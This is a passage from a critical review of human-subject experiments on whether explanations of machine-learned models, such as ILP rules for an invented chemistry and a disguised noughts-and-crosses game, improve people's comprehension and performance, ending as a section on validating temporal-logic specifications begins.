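The four groups differed in accuracy, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049). People did better than the default group with clustering (p = 0.009) and with both simplifications (p = 0.016). Saribatur and colleagues report no correction for multiple comparisons. Four groups give six possible pairs, so the strictest common correction would require a p-value below 0.0083, which neither result reaches. Removal alone had no significant effect on accuracy. The researchers suggest that the full explanations may already have been simple enough, which would fit the proposal that explanations help only within a certain range of complexity.

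The evidence on speed is stronger (p = 0.001). People who got both simplifications answered faster than the default group and faster than those who got only clustering. Removal was the only difference between getting both and getting only clustering, so it seems to save time when the explanation is also clustered. But the paper reports no significant difference in time between removal alone and the default, so its claim that removal reduces effort goes slightly beyond the results.

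The groups were also very uneven. The default and clustering groups had 19 people each, the removal group had 15, and the group with both clustering and removal had 44. These add up to 97, but the paper reports a sample of 99. The gender counts also add up to 97, and subtracting the reported exclusions from the number of people who finished gives 98. The discrepancy is small, but adding or removing two people could easily move a p-value of 0.049 across the significance threshold.

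The clustered explanations may have worked better because they revealed more of the rule, rather than because grouping itself helped. The full explanation for a flower in water mentions water but not mud, which would also satisfy the rule. The clustered explanation mentions both. A participant in the default group could learn about mud only if the other example happened to live there.

The results might also differ with other test cases. The researchers used all the specimens in each domain, including those in the test, to decide which details were irrelevant. As a result, nobody who had learned a shortened rule met a specimen for which a missing condition mattered. A fairer test of removing conditions would include a few such specimens, like the smooth-leaved flower, because a shortened explanation leaves people unprepared for them.

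The groups did not differ significantly in their confidence or in how useful they rated the explanations. If Saribatur and colleagues had only asked for opinions, they would have found no benefit from either simplification.

### Choosing features that readers understand

Two explanations of the same length can differ in how familiar their words are. In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) took this into account before training a model by asking people to rate how well they understood each feature in two datasets. One dataset was about customers who leave a telephone company, and the other was about medical signs of smoking. Each feature received about 30 ratings. Some features that look simple, such as hearing in the right ear, scored fairly low, perhaps because people did not know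 the unit of measurement.

The researchers then trained two models on each dataset. One used the five most informative features. The other used the five that people understood best among the eight or nine most informative. For smoking, this replaced a liver enzyme and serum creatinine with age and weight, while height, gender and haemoglobin stayed. Balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, hardly changed. For smoking, it was 75.5% with the best-understood features and 75.4% with the most informative ones. For customers, it was 75.3% and 75.4%, respectively.

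Both models were random forests, which combine many decision trees and are too large to read. The explanations were sentences that listed the five features and whether each supported the prediction. Their length therefore stayed roughly constant while the vocabulary changed.

When 59 people rated single explanations on a scale from 10 to 50, those with familiar features scored only 1.0 point higher for customers and 0.1 higher for smoking, and neither difference was significant. When another 60 people saw two explanations side by side and chose the one they understood better, they picked the one with familiar features 62% of the time for customers and 67% for smoking. A direct choice is more sensitive to small differences, which may explain why only this comparison showed an effect. But it measures how well people think they understand, and Rossberg and colleagues recommend testing actual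 comprehension next, for instance by asking people to predict the model's output for a new customer.

The method also limits what readers can learn. A doctor may want to see a measurement such as creatinine in an explanation, but the method would remove it if the raters were members of the public who didn't recognize it. The raters need to be the people who will read the explanations.

### What a length count predicts

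Length is a good predictor of how hard a model looks. It also predicts how long people take to answer questions if they have to search the whole text, as they did with the aliens' rules. It is a much weaker predictor of how many questions they get right, at least when they can see the rules and take their time.

Counting the parts of an explanation doesn't capture how they relate to one another or to the reader. The decision list was short because each rule left its exclusions unstated. Readers may have to look at another line to understand a named concept, and they have to return to the same rule if it is recursive. An unfamiliar word counts the same as a familiar one. Length can even mislead, since "water or mud" is longer than "water" but covers more cases.

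The number of leaves also does not reflect how many cases reach each leaf. In a balanced tree with eight leaves and two-way splits, every case needs three tests. If the tree is instead a chain, with one leaf splitting off at each step, a case needs between one and seven. If half of all cases stop at the first leaf, half of the rest at the second, and so on, the chain needs only about two tests on average, fewer than the balanced tree. If every leaf is equally common, the chain needs 4.4. Piltaver and colleagues propose measures that weight each leaf by the share of cases that reach it, which would distinguish these situations, while the leaf count is eight in all of them.

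## Do people do better with the learned rules than without them?

Comparing two versions of a model can show which one is easier to use, but not whether people need either of them. Testing that requires a group of people who never see the model.

### The explanatory effect

Suppose 20 people read a learned rule for recognising edible mushrooms and then classify 90% of new mushrooms correctly. The rule is valuable if people who saw only the examples it was learned from get 60% right, but it adds little if they get 89% right.

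Muggleton and colleagues defined both of these scores in 2018. Write E for a set of examples and M(E) for the program that a learning system M produces from them. Machine-aided comprehension, C(S,M(E)), is the comprehensibility score of that program for a population S. Unaided comprehension, C(S,E), is the same kind of score for people who have studied only the examples. Ai and colleagues later named the difference the explanatory effect:

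```
explanatory effect = C(S,M(E)) - C(S,E)
```

For the mushrooms, the effect is either 30 percentage points or one. An explanation is beneficial if the effect is above zero and harmful if it is below. Ai and colleagues also allow any explanation based on the program, such as a sentence or a picture, in place of the program itself. Ai's later doctoral thesis, *Effects of machine-learned logic theories on human comprehension in machine-human teaching*, describes the measure as applicable to machine explanations in any format.

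The comparison is fair only if the two groups are alike and the program was learned from the same examples that the unaided group studied. Otherwise, one group could do better because its members are more able or because the program drew on extra data. The questions also have to make sense to someone who has never seen the program. Researchers can ask an unaided group whether a mushroom is edible, but not what a rule set will output. Many published scores for trees and rule sets come from the second kind of question, so there is no unaided score to compare them with.

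### An invented chemistry

In December 2016, Muggleton and colleagues ran an experiment that included this comparison. They disguised the grandparent program as chemistry, with meaningless names for the relations and a target called `exo`, short for "exothermic". Slides by Muggleton and colleagues show part of the material:

```
Facts:          q1(ab,ac)     q2(aa,ac)
Test results:   exo(ac,an)    not exo(aa,ab)

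Learned rules:  exo(X,Y) :- q1(X,Z), q1(Z,Y).
                exo(X,Y) :- q1(X,Z), q2(Z,Y).
                exo(X,Y) :- q2(X,Z), q2(Z,Y).
                exo(X,Y) :- q2(X,Z), q1(Z,Y).
```

`q1` stands for `father` and `q2` for `mother`, so `exo` means "grandparent". The statement `exo(aa,ab)` is false because `aa` and `ab` are the two parents of `ac`. The ILP system Metagol learned the four rules from the test results.

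The participants were 43 cognitive science undergraduates at Osnabrück with a good background in Prolog and none in ILP. They took part during a lecture, on their own computers, and needed about 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned 22 students to look for the rule themselves. These students saw the facts and test results, tried to describe the concept in Prolog or plain language, and took a seven-question test. They then saw Metagol's rules and took a second test with the same structure. The other 21 students did an unrelated task, to even out time and mental effort, then saw the rules and took only the second test.

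Of the 22 students who had to look for the rule, 13 wrote something down and one got it right. Most of the failed attempts either missed some of the positive examples or covered some of the negative ones. The successful student had full marks on both tests, and the researchers left this student out of the averages:

| Group | Mean score before seeing the rules (of 7) | Mean score after seeing the rules |
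|---|---|---|
| Looked for the rule first (21 students) | 1.76 | 5.24 |
| Saw the rules at once (21 students) | not tested | 4.33 |

### What the scores support

The students who had looked for the rule got 3.48 more questions right after they saw it, a gain Muggleton and colleagues found highly significant (p < 0.001). But by the second test, these students had also practised on the same kinds of question and spent more time with the facts. No group took both tests without seeing the rules, so nobody knows how much these students would have improved anyway.

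Comparing 1.76 with 4.33 is cleaner because both scores come from a group's first test and participants were assigned to groups at random. The explanatory effect is then 2.57 questions, a rise from 25% to 62%. The paper reports no significance test for this difference, but the published standard deviations (2.07 and 2.39) imply a standard error of 0.69 and a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 4.0 questions. The rules therefore almost certainly raised scores, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

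Leaving out the successful student makes the effect look slightly larger, since the other group might also have included someone who could find the rule, and that score was kept. With the student included, the unaided average rises to 2.00 and the effect falls to 2.33.

The "don't know" option probably matters more, because many of the unaided students seem to have ticked it when they could have guessed. The rules may have raised scores partly by making students willing to answer. If everyone in the unaided group had guessed, they would have averaged about three correct answers, and the effect would have been about 1.33 questions, roughly half the measured effect. This estimate is cautious, because some students who had the rules may also have ticked "don't know".

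Ai and colleagues dealt with the practice problem in their 2020 experiments with noughts and crosses and its disguised version. Both groups chose moves in 15 positions before training and in 15 rotated or mirrored versions afterwards. During training, everyone chose between two moves in each of nine positions and then learned which was right, but only one group received explanations. Practice should help both groups about equally, so if one group improves more, the explanations are the likely reason.

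### Whether it helps to look for the rule first

Students who looked for the rules themselves before being shown them scored 0.91 higher, once they had the rules, than students who were shown them immediately. The difference was not significant (p = 0.119). Muggleton and colleagues had predicted no difference and count the result as support, but the experiment was too small to tell whether there was one.

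A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level. The two standard deviations, 1.92 and 2.39, combine to 2.17:

```
n = 2 x (1.96 + 0.84)^2 x (standard deviation / difference)^2
  = 2 x 7.84 x (2.17 / 0.91)^2
  = 89
```

A small correction for having estimated the standard deviation makes the number of people needed in each group about 90. With 21 people in each group, the chance of detecting a difference of this size was about one in four. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.4 to 2.3 questions, so looking for the rule first could have done nothing or helped a lot. Even 90 may be too few, because the difference of 0.91 is itself a rough estimate. If the true difference is half a question, each group would need about 300 people.

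*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) cites several studies in which learners did not always benefit from explanations given without a concrete problem. That evidence suggests teachers who use learned rules could let people struggle with examples before showing them the rule. But the 0.91 could also come just from practice with the test questions.

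### Whether this was ultra-strong machine learning

Muggleton and colleagues call their result a "world first demonstration" of ultra-strong machine learning, in which a machine's output makes people perform better than the data alone would. There were earlier attempts. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) mention in passing, in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, that their project tried using learning systems to teach children algebra between 1984 and 1986, with positive results in a pilot. Such a brief mention does little to challenge the claim of being first. There is more reason to doubt how much the 2016 experiment demonstrated.

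One objection is that the students received the answer and only had to apply it. A list of all the pairs for which `exo` is true would probably have raised scores even more than the rules did. The family tree with the same structure has only 16 such pairs, so students could have looked up every answer without understanding anything. A positive explanatory effect therefore doesn't prove that students understood the rules. If the questions had been about a new set of facts, students could still have used the rules but not the list.

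The researchers wanted an unfamiliar domain, so they also made it fictitious. This kept prior knowledge out of the scores, but it meant that nobody could be an expert in the domain, and Michie was interested in experts. In 1988 he and Hayes-Michie hoped to build systems that could teach experts about problems too complex for anyone to master unaided, and they chose chess endgames as their test case. They sent 13 chess masters and endgame specialists a computer's 71-move win with a queen against two bishops, and asked them to describe its main features. Only three replied, and one could see no pattern in the order of the manoeuvres. Teaching such people to win this endgame would be a far harder test for a program than conveying the idea of a grandparent.

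*Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* describes a chemistry project in which an ILP system produced 59 rules about the activity of 55 drugs. Researchers merged these by hand into seven rules, choosing the features that came up most often. The seven rules predicted about 85% of comparisons correctly, against about 67% for learning programs on their own. The researchers evidently made good use of the learned rules, but Michie mentions no group of chemists who worked from the same data without them, so it is unknown how much the rules' explanations helped.

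Finally, every student already knew the concept "grandparent" and would have recognised it at once if told that `q1` and `q2` stood for "father" and "mother". Muggleton and colleagues conclude that the chemistry domain is "too complex for humans" to find the rule from examples. That conclusion is too strong, since one student did find the rule, nine wrote nothing down, and the whole session lasted about 20 minutes.

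Michie reports a similar case. People saw rows of six numbers that gave the positions of a white king, a white rook and a black king, and had to work out which positions were illegal with White to move. The row 7 6 3 7 3 8 is illegal because the rook on (3,7) attacks the black king on (3,8), which cannot be in check when it is White's turn. After several hours, people had found no meaningful pattern. But Jane Mitchell, a professional data analyst who could use any statistical tools, had the complete rule after two days. Likewise, the failures in Osnabrück show only that the chemistry rule is hard to find quickly, and people with more time and skill might still find it.

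Muggleton and colleagues could reply that Michie's criterion requires only better performance, not experts, new discoveries or deep insight, and that students who can apply a rule they could not find are performing better. Most people who do long division could not have invented the method, but it is just as useful to them.

This reply is right about the criterion, and the experiment met it. But the criterion is easier to meet than its name suggests, because the four rules would have helped the students just as much if a person had written them. Metagol's contribution was to find the rules from examples, where almost all the students had failed.

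The students also had trouble using the rules. Those who saw them immediately got 62% of the questions right, whereas the earlier class at Osnabrück averaged 5.9 out of 7 (84%) on the grandparent program. The comparison is rough, because the earlier class had practised on "grandfather" first and half of them had a shorter version of the program. Still, it suggests that students who know Prolog find even four short rules hard to use when the domain means nothing to them.

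Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that further studies are needed to strengthen their results. In 2022, Ai and colleagues reported a trial that taught sorting to people with no programming background. The target was again a textbook algorithm, merge sort. Participants who also studied explanations from learned rules adapted their strategies and performed better.

### How much an explanation could help

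An experiment may also find no effect because there was little to gain. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes estimating the possible gain before testing an explanation on people. The estimate starts from a decision's possible actions, the possible states of the world, the payoff for each combination of action and state, and data on how often each state occurs.

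In an example from Guo and colleagues, a doctor decides whether to do a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, an unnecessary one is worth 0, and doing no biopsy is worth 0.5. If 40% of patients have the disease (the patient figures here are made up), a biopsy for everyone is worth 0.4 on average and a biopsy for no one is worth 0.5. The best policy that ignores differences between patients therefore earns 0.5, which they call the baseline.

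Now suppose the patients' records divide them into two equal groups, with risks of 70% and 10%. An ideal decision-maker would do a biopsy only in the high-risk group and earn (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. This is the benchmark, the most anyone could earn with the available information. Guo and colleagues call the difference of 0.1 the theoretic value of explanation. If the risks were 45% and 35% instead, the best choice would be no biopsy in either group, and the difference would be zero. A doctor could then understand perfectly why some patients are at higher risk, but that understanding wouldn't improve this decision.

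Guo and colleagues estimate a theoretic value of about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline, when they use hospital records and chest X-rays instead of made-up figures and keep the payoffs the same. So there is some room for explanations to help.

The ideal decision-maker gains nothing from the explanation. A program computes it from the patient's data and the model's prediction, so it adds no information to them. The explanation can help real people only because they don't use all the information they have. The chemistry experiment was similar, because Metagol learned its rules from the same test results that the students had.

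The next step is to collect people's decisions without the explanation and estimate how much of the possible gain they already achieve. Guo and colleagues did this for two earlier studies of people working with an AI system. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews, and without explanations they achieved only about a fifth of the possible gain. Accuracy rose by 10 percentage points when the system highlighted the words behind its prediction, by 8 points when it showed similar reviews, and by 7 points when it highlighted words at random, so much of the benefit may not have come from the content of the explanations. The chemistry experiment had no comparable control, such as a group that received irrelevant rules.

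In the other study, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Guo and colleagues estimate that these explanations added almost nothing to what people's own judgments already captured, and write that their method would have predicted the failure. They may well be right, but they did the analysis after the results were known, so the method has not yet been shown to predict results in advance.

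The method also has practical limits. It needs data with known right answers and, when the cases are images or long texts, a way to group similar ones. Without grouping, every case is unique, and the ideal decision-maker can memorise the answers and look perfect. The estimated benchmark therefore depends on the grouping. People may also know things that the data leave out, such as what a doctor notices when examining a patient, which makes the benchmark too low.

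The chemistry test is simple enough not to need this. The baseline is 3, the score expected from guessing, and the benchmark is full marks, so students could gain four points over guessing. Those who saw the rules at once gained 1.33 points, a third of the possible gain. The unaided students scored 1.76, which is below the baseline. Guo and colleagues warn that people who do worse than the baseline could improve without any explanation, just by learning how common each outcome is. In Osnabrück, telling the unaided students to guess rather than tick "don't know" would probably have been enough to raise their scores.

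## When an explanation makes people perform worse

In the chemistry experiment, students scored higher with the learned rules than without them, but explanations can also make people perform worse. In 2020, Ai and colleagues reported an experiment in which explanations of a game strategy seemed to help people in some positions and hurt them in others. To explain the difference, they proposed two limits on a learned program, together called the cognitive window.

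### The Island Game

This game is a disguised version of noughts and crosses. The board has three islands with three territories each, and every territory has one or more resources. Two players, Blue and Orange, take turns claiming a territory. The first to hold a whole island or three territories with the same resource wins.

Noughts and crosses has eight winning lines. If the islands stand for the three rows, the other five lines become five resources, so a corner has two resources, the centre has three and the middle of a side has one. The two games therefore have the same structure, but Island Game players can't see at a glance that three territories form a diagonal.

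The test positions were of three kinds, in which Blue could force a win in one, two or three of its own moves. In noughts and crosses, a single game can pass through all three, with X to move each time:

```
three moves      two moves       one move
  X . .            X . .           X O X
  O . .            O X .           O X .
  . . .            . . O           . . O
```

In the first position, X takes the centre and threatens to complete the diagonal, so O has to block in the bottom right corner. This leads to the second position, where X takes the top right corner to make two pairs. A pair is two of one player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. O can block only one of them, so X wins on the next move.

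The ILP system MIPlain learned rules for all three kinds of position. The rules for the two easier kinds amount to this:

```
win_1(A,B)   :- move(A,B), won(B).

win_2(A,B)   :- move(A,B), win_2_1(B).
win_2_1(B)   :- number_of_pairs(B,x,2), number_of_pairs(B,o,0).
```

A move wins at once if it produces a won board. It wins in two if it leaves X with two pairs and O with none. To win in three, X makes one pair, which O has to block, and then plays a move that wins in two. The full three-move rule has seven clauses.

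Ai and colleagues turned the rules into short texts and pictures, with some adjustments by hand. During training, people learned which of two moves was right, and the explanation group also saw why that move works, in green, and what goes wrong after the other, in red. Both groups had learned about pairs beforehand. The tests before and after training each had five positions of each kind.

### A gain and a loss

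The main sample was 90 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The analysis covers 58 of them, 29 with explanations and 29 without.

| Moves needed to win | Result with explanations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| One | No significant benefit | not reported |
| Two | Higher scores than the group without explanations | 0.028 |
| Three | Scores fell after training | 0.005 |

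An average over all 15 positions would have hidden much of this, because the gain and the loss would have partly cancelled out.

The loss has somewhat stronger statistical support than the gain. Three kinds of position require at least three tests, and the strictest common correction would then require a p-value below 0.017, which only the loss has.

However, a negative explanatory effect means doing worse than the group without explanations, and it isn't clear that the test of the loss in performance compared the two groups. Ai and colleagues report that the two groups started level and that the explanation group's performance then fell. If the p-value of 0.005 refers to that fall, it doesn't rule out that the group without explanations also got worse, for instance because people were tired.

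Thirty of the crowdworkers also explained some of their moves in writing. In three-move positions, 14 of the 29 moves described by the group with explanations were correct, compared with 15 of 29 in the group without. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the explanations made people perform worse, because the researchers preferred to ask about wrong or hesitant moves, which would make the groups look more alike.

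Crowdworkers' descriptions of two-move wins were hardly better with explanations. On the researchers' five-level scale, 2 of 37 descriptions reached one of the top two levels with explanations, compared with 1 of 33 without, a difference too small to mean anything. Students did better, with 9 of 23 reaching those levels with explanations and 1 of 9 without, but those answers came from only nine students in one group and four in the other. Ai and colleagues nevertheless count these results as confirmation that the learned rules improve people's descriptions of two-move wins.

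### How much a reader can take in

The cognitive window develops Michie's 1982 idea of a "human window" of programs that demand neither too much memory nor too much calculation. For noughts and crosses, a table of the best move in every position would take no thought to use, but nobody could memorise it. The instruction "try every possible continuation" is easy to memorise but exhausting to follow. A rule about pairs requires less memory than the table and less calculation than trying every continuation.

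The first limit is about memory and learning. Ai and colleagues assume that people learn a rule by searching through possible programs, much as MIPlain does. MIPlain builds each clause from a template, called a metarule, such as this one:

```
P(x,y) :- Q(x,z), R(z,y)
```

Putting `p` in place of P and `p1` in place of both Q and R gives the grandparent rule. To count the possible programs, suppose that there are m templates and p predicates, and that each clause has at most j conditions. A clause then has up to 1 + j slots (one for the predicate it defines and j for its conditions), and any of the p predicates can go in each slot. That makes m × p^(1+j) possible clauses. If the people in a group can comprehend at most n clauses, the largest space they can search is

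```
B = m^n x p^((1+j)n)
```

For the Island Game, the paper uses four templates, two predicates (`move` and `number_of_pairs`) and two conditions per clause. One clause can therefore take 4 × 2^3 = 32 forms. The paper sets n at four for students, and the count grows quickly with the number of clauses:

```
two clauses:      32^2  =           1,024
four clauses:     32^4  =       1,048,576
seven clauses:    32^7  =  34,359,738,368
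```

The limit for students is therefore 1,048,576 programs. The seven-clause rule for three-move wins belongs to a space about 33,000 times larger. The theory predicts that explaining a program from a space above the limit will make people perform worse, because they will learn only part of the program and make mistakes when they apply that part.

The large numbers make the limit look more precise than it is. Once the templates, predicates and conditions are fixed, the size of the space depends only on the number of clauses, so the formula amounts to "no more than four clauses for students". The count is also rough because it includes only `move` and `number_of_pairs` as options for the slots, although the program also needs names such as `win_2` for the rules it defines.

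A more basic objection is that someone who reads an explanation has been given the answer, so they don't have to search through possibilities, as they may well do when discovering a strategy from examples. Their performance is probably limited more by how much they can follow and remember than by how many other programs could have existed.

It is also uncertain whether learning half a rule does harm. In the first position above, X is in the top left corner and O is below it. A player who remembers only "make a pair" has four possible moves, and three of them still force a win. The fourth, the bottom right corner, does not, because O blocks in the centre and makes a pair of its own, which X has to block. So in this position half the rule would probably serve a beginner better than a guess. Perhaps the explanations did harm in some other way, such as by leading people to give up a method that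 had worked for them, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

### Whether a rule saves any work

The second limit concerns the effort of applying a rule. Ai and colleagues estimate this effort, which they call cognitive cost, by counting the symbols a person would have to keep in mind while running the program. Each predicate and each variable counts as one, and each constant counts as its number of characters. A noughts and crosses board counts as ten, one for the board and one for each of its nine squares.

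The paper works out the cost of finding a single legal move. The program starts with a known board and an unknown next board, fills in the next board, and reports success:

```
move(board1, B)           1 + 10 + 1    =  12
move(board1, board2)      1 + 10 + 10   =  21
true                                        1
                                total      34
```

The paper then compares the effort of applying the learned rule with the effort of solving the problem more directly. The direct solution is a program that needs as few background predicates as possible. Here that program comes from MIGO, the earlier system on which MIPlain is based, and its only background predicates define a legal move and a won board. If the learned rule doesn't take less effort to apply than this program, the theory predicts that explaining the rule won't help.

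A rule can save work in finding a win in two moves. Suppose X is considering the top right corner in the second position above. Without the idea of pairs, X has to imagine each of O's four replies and find a winning answer to each. That makes eight imagined moves, which take 168 symbols at 21 per completed move. With MIPlain's rule, X only has to count the pairs on one board, once for each player. Each count takes 13 symbols (one for the predicate, ten for the board, one for the player and one for the number), so the two take 26. These figures leave out parts of both calculations, but using the rule clearly takes much less work.

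For a win in one move, MIPlain and MIGO learned the same rule, which is to try a move and see whether it wins. The explanation therefore saves no work, so the theory predicts no benefit.

The direct solution may be a poor model of how people learn without explanations, though, because they too had learned about pairs before the training began. Some may have worked out for themselves that two pairs are better than one. If so, the explanation saved less work than the comparison with MIGO suggests.

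### Whether the results support the window

The window fits the crowdworkers' results. The rules for one-move wins save no work and didn't help, the rule for two-move wins is short and saves work, and the rule for three-move wins is too long. But the theory has two limits and the experiment had only three kinds of position, so the theory was very likely to fit.

The limit on how many clauses people can comprehend came from the same experiment. Ai and colleagues counted how many of the rule's four conditions about pairs were mentioned in each written description of a three-move win. Few crowdworkers mentioned more than one, and few students mentioned more than two. The researchers took this to mean a limit of two clauses for crowdworkers and four for students, and used those limits to explain why the seven-clause rule did harm. Since the two-move rule has two clauses and the three-move rule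 has seven, any limit from two to six would have given the same explanation. People may also understand more of a strategy than they can put into words, as some students did in the family experiment.

A better test would set the limit in advance and then teach strategies with, say, three, four and five clauses. If the limit for crowdworkers is two clauses, all three strategies should make people perform worse. The strategies would also need to be equally hard to work out without help. In the Island Game, the longest rule went with the positions that required the most thinking ahead, so its length may not have caused the worse performance.

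Before the Island Game, Ai and colleagues had run three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, on undergraduates at Imperial College London, pupils at a German middle school and crowdworkers. None showed a consistent effect of explanations. The researchers reasonably attribute this to the adults' familiarity with the game, which is why they later disguised it, and to the amount of information the pupils had to take in. Still, a positive finding that follows three trials without a clear result should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

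The analysis excluded 32 of the 90 crowdworkers because their scores before training were more than one standard deviation from the average. This removed people who had little room to improve and people who were struggling with the interface. The exclusion shouldn't favour either of the groups being compared, because it used scores from before the training. But a different cut-off might have raised a p-value of 0.028 above 0.05, and the results don't apply to beginners who scored very low or to strong players.

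The student sample is too small to settle any of this. Thirteen students from the University of Bamberg took part, but after the same selection, only two people without explanations were compared with seven who had them. The groups were so uneven because some students left during the experiment. There was no significant effect, but almost no effect could have reached significance with only two people in one group.

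### Teaching merging before sorting

If a strategy is too long to learn at once, Ai and colleagues suggested, a teacher can split it into easier steps and explain each one briefly. Their next experiment tested whether the order of lessons matters. Instead of playing the Island Game, participants had to put fruits in order of weight, using a balance that compared two at a time.

One lesson was about merging, which means combining two rows of fruit that are already in order into one ordered row. The efficient way is to compare the lightest fruit left in each row, move the lighter of the two to the new row, and repeat. When one row is empty, the rest of the other can follow without further comparisons. The other lesson was about sorting an unordered row of six to ten fruits. Someone who can merge can also sort by treating each fruit as a row of one and merging rows until only one is left, a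 method called merge sort.

The experiment split participants into four groups. Half of the participants learned merging before sorting, and the other half learned sorting first. Within each half, some saw explanations of merging based on rules from the ILP system Metagol_O, and the others saw only whether their answers were right. Nobody saw explanations of sorting, since these would have revealed how to merge to people who hadn't learned it yet.

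Ai and colleagues recruited 124 people from Mechanical Turk, gave them a short test of abstract reasoning, and analysed the 79 who scored within one standard deviation of the average. They scored each answer to a sorting question from 0 to 1, based on the rank correlation between the participant's order and the correct one. For example, the order 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 gets 0.66 because only the 6 is out of place. If the correlation is negative, the score is half its absolute value, in case the participant sorted from heavy to light by mistake, so a completely reversed order gets 0.5.

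People who learned merging first did better on the final sorting test (F = 10.4, p = 0.001). Explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting scores and did not significantly change the effect of learning order.

The researchers had predicted the effect of order by again counting possible programs. If a learner already has merging as a single step, the program for sorting needs three clauses and uses eight predicates. Without merging, it needs five clauses and uses six predicates. They compared 3 × ln 8 with 5 × ln 6, which is equivalent to comparing 8^3 = 512 with 6^5 = 7,776. The smaller number means fewer possibilities to search, so sorting should be easier to learn after merging.

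A simpler explanation is that people who learned sorting first may have forgotten more of it by the time they were tested. Everyone took the sorting test at the end, so this group had the whole merging lesson and a merging test between practising sorting and being tested on it. People who learned merging first went almost straight from practising sorting to the test. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that the position of a lesson can affect how well people remember it, but argue that participants also changed their methods, which goes beyond better recall. A second sorting test a day later, when the last lesson was no longer fresh for anyone, would have helped to separate the two explanations.

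### Did the explanations change how people sorted?

The researchers identified methods by comparing the order in which each person weighed the fruits with the steps of 24 sorting programs. The table shows the method whose use grew most in each group between practice and the test. The scores are estimates from the published averages for answers that used the method and answers that didn't.

| First lesson | Explanations | People | Method that grew most | Used it in practice | Used it in the test | Mean sorting score |
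|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Yes | 20 | Quick sort | 7 | 13 | 0.75 |
| Merging | No | 20 | Merge sort | 2 | 9 | 0.83 |
| Sorting | Yes | 20 | Dictionary sort | 4 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Sorting | No | 19 | Insertion sort | 7 | 18 | 0.70 |

In quick sort, a person picks one fruit, divides the others into a lighter pile and a heavier pile, and repeats this with each pile. In insertion sort, they take one fruit at a time and put it in its place in a growing row. Dictionary sort also builds a row this way but finds each fruit's place faster, by starting in the middle of the row and halving the part that remains.

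Ai and colleagues conclude that learning merging first, with explanations, led people to adopt quick sort, an efficient method that also worked better. In that group, answers that used quick sort scored 0.83 on average and the others 0.73 (p = 0.043). But this compares answers within one group, and in the group that learned merging first without explanations, even the answers that didn't use quick sort averaged 0.83. The explanations therefore didn't raise scores, and the group that had them scored lower overall, although not significantly.

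The increase in quick sort use may not be real either. The researchers counted a person as using a method if at least one of their answers matched it, but practice had four sorting questions and the test had eight. During practice, 17.5% of the first group's answers matched quick sort. If every answer had that chance of matching, about 11 of the 20 people would match at least once in four questions, and about 16 would in eight. The count would then rise by five even if nobody changed their method, and it actually rose by six.

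The same problem affects the result for insertion sort, but the result for merge sort is more convincing. Among people who learned merging first without explanations, merge sort's share of all answers rose from 2.5% to 10%. The extra questions can't explain this rise, so some of these people probably did apply merging to sorting. With explanations, the share rose only from zero to 2.5%, so this is evidence for an effect of lesson order rather than of the machine's explanations.

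### What the two experiments establish about harm

The sorting experiment found no harm from explanations, which is hard to reconcile with the first limit. The learned rule for merging has three clauses. If crowdworkers can comprehend only two, as Ai and colleagues inferred from the Island Game, explaining the rule should have made people worse at merging, but their average score hardly changed. The researchers attribute this result to the second limit, since the rule saves no work compared with the direct solution. That would explain why the explanation didn't help, but not why it did no harm. Three clauses about weighing fruit may be easier to understand than three about a board game, but then a limit measured in clauses would not apply across tasks.

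The lack of a significant benefit is also weak evidence for the second limit. The theory predicts that an explanation which saves no work will not help, and the researchers treat the non-significant difference as confirmation. But the groups may have been too small to show a modest benefit. In slides from 2023, Ai and colleagues more cautiously call the result a "partial confirmation" of the window.

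The direct evidence of harm is one significant fall in scores, in one kind of position, among 29 crowdworkers. This makes it plausible that an explanation can hurt performance when the strategy is long and people have to apply it from memory after a brief lesson. It doesn't show whether length was the cause or how long is too long. Changing the order of lessons might help, but nobody tested this where the harm occurred, for instance by making sure people had mastered two-move wins before explaining three-move wins.

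Later descriptions often make stronger claims. The published theory sets out when an explanation will fail to help. It doesn't say that an explanation within both limits will help, yet the 2023 slides equate being within both limits with a beneficial effect. *Effects of explaining machine-learned logic programs for human comprehension and discovery* (Ai, 2023) presents the two limits as axioms, although the papers call them conjectures. In the 2025 trial of explanations by language models, Muggleton and colleagues describe the dependence on complexity as a consistent finding of this line of research, but of the earlier experiments they cite, only the Island Game showed a loss in performance. Ai's doctoral thesis more cautiously describes the theory as "preliminary".

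No independent group appears to have repeated either experiment. Largely the same researchers ran the 2025 trial, which found no significant effect of explanations in either direction among 144 people. Ai also notes very few attempts to study how explanations of logic programs affect people.

Ai and colleagues cite a study by Stumpf, Bussone and O'Sullivan that found a different kind of harm. People had an intelligent system's advice in front of them and relied on it too much, even when the system's explanations were inaccurate. In the Island Game the explanations were correct and people had to play without them, so the study by Stumpf and colleagues can't confirm that an accurate but complicated rule makes people worse at a task.

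## Can readers tell whether a specification is right?

In most of the experiments so far, people had to use a model but were not asked whether it was the right one. Someone who approves a robot's rules before the robot starts moving has to judge whether obeying those rules guarantees the result they want. Engineers call this validation. Verification checks whether a system obeys its specification, and software can often do it automatically. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) sums up verification as "did we build the software right?" and validation as "did we build the right software?"

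A reader can apply a specification by checking one behaviour against it, but validating it means considering every behaviour it allows. A robot that can stay put or step in four directions has 5^30, or about 9 × 10^20, possible routes of 30 steps. A single bad route that the specification allows is enough to show that it is wrong, so the reader may not need to check them all. Showing that it is right takes a general argument, because finding good routes does not rule out a bad one.

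### A specification that reads well and permits failure

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what happens over time. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a sequence of states with four main operators:

| Symbols | In words | True if |
|---|---|---|
| G(x) | always x | x holds now and in every later state |
| F(x) | eventually x | x holds now or in some later state |
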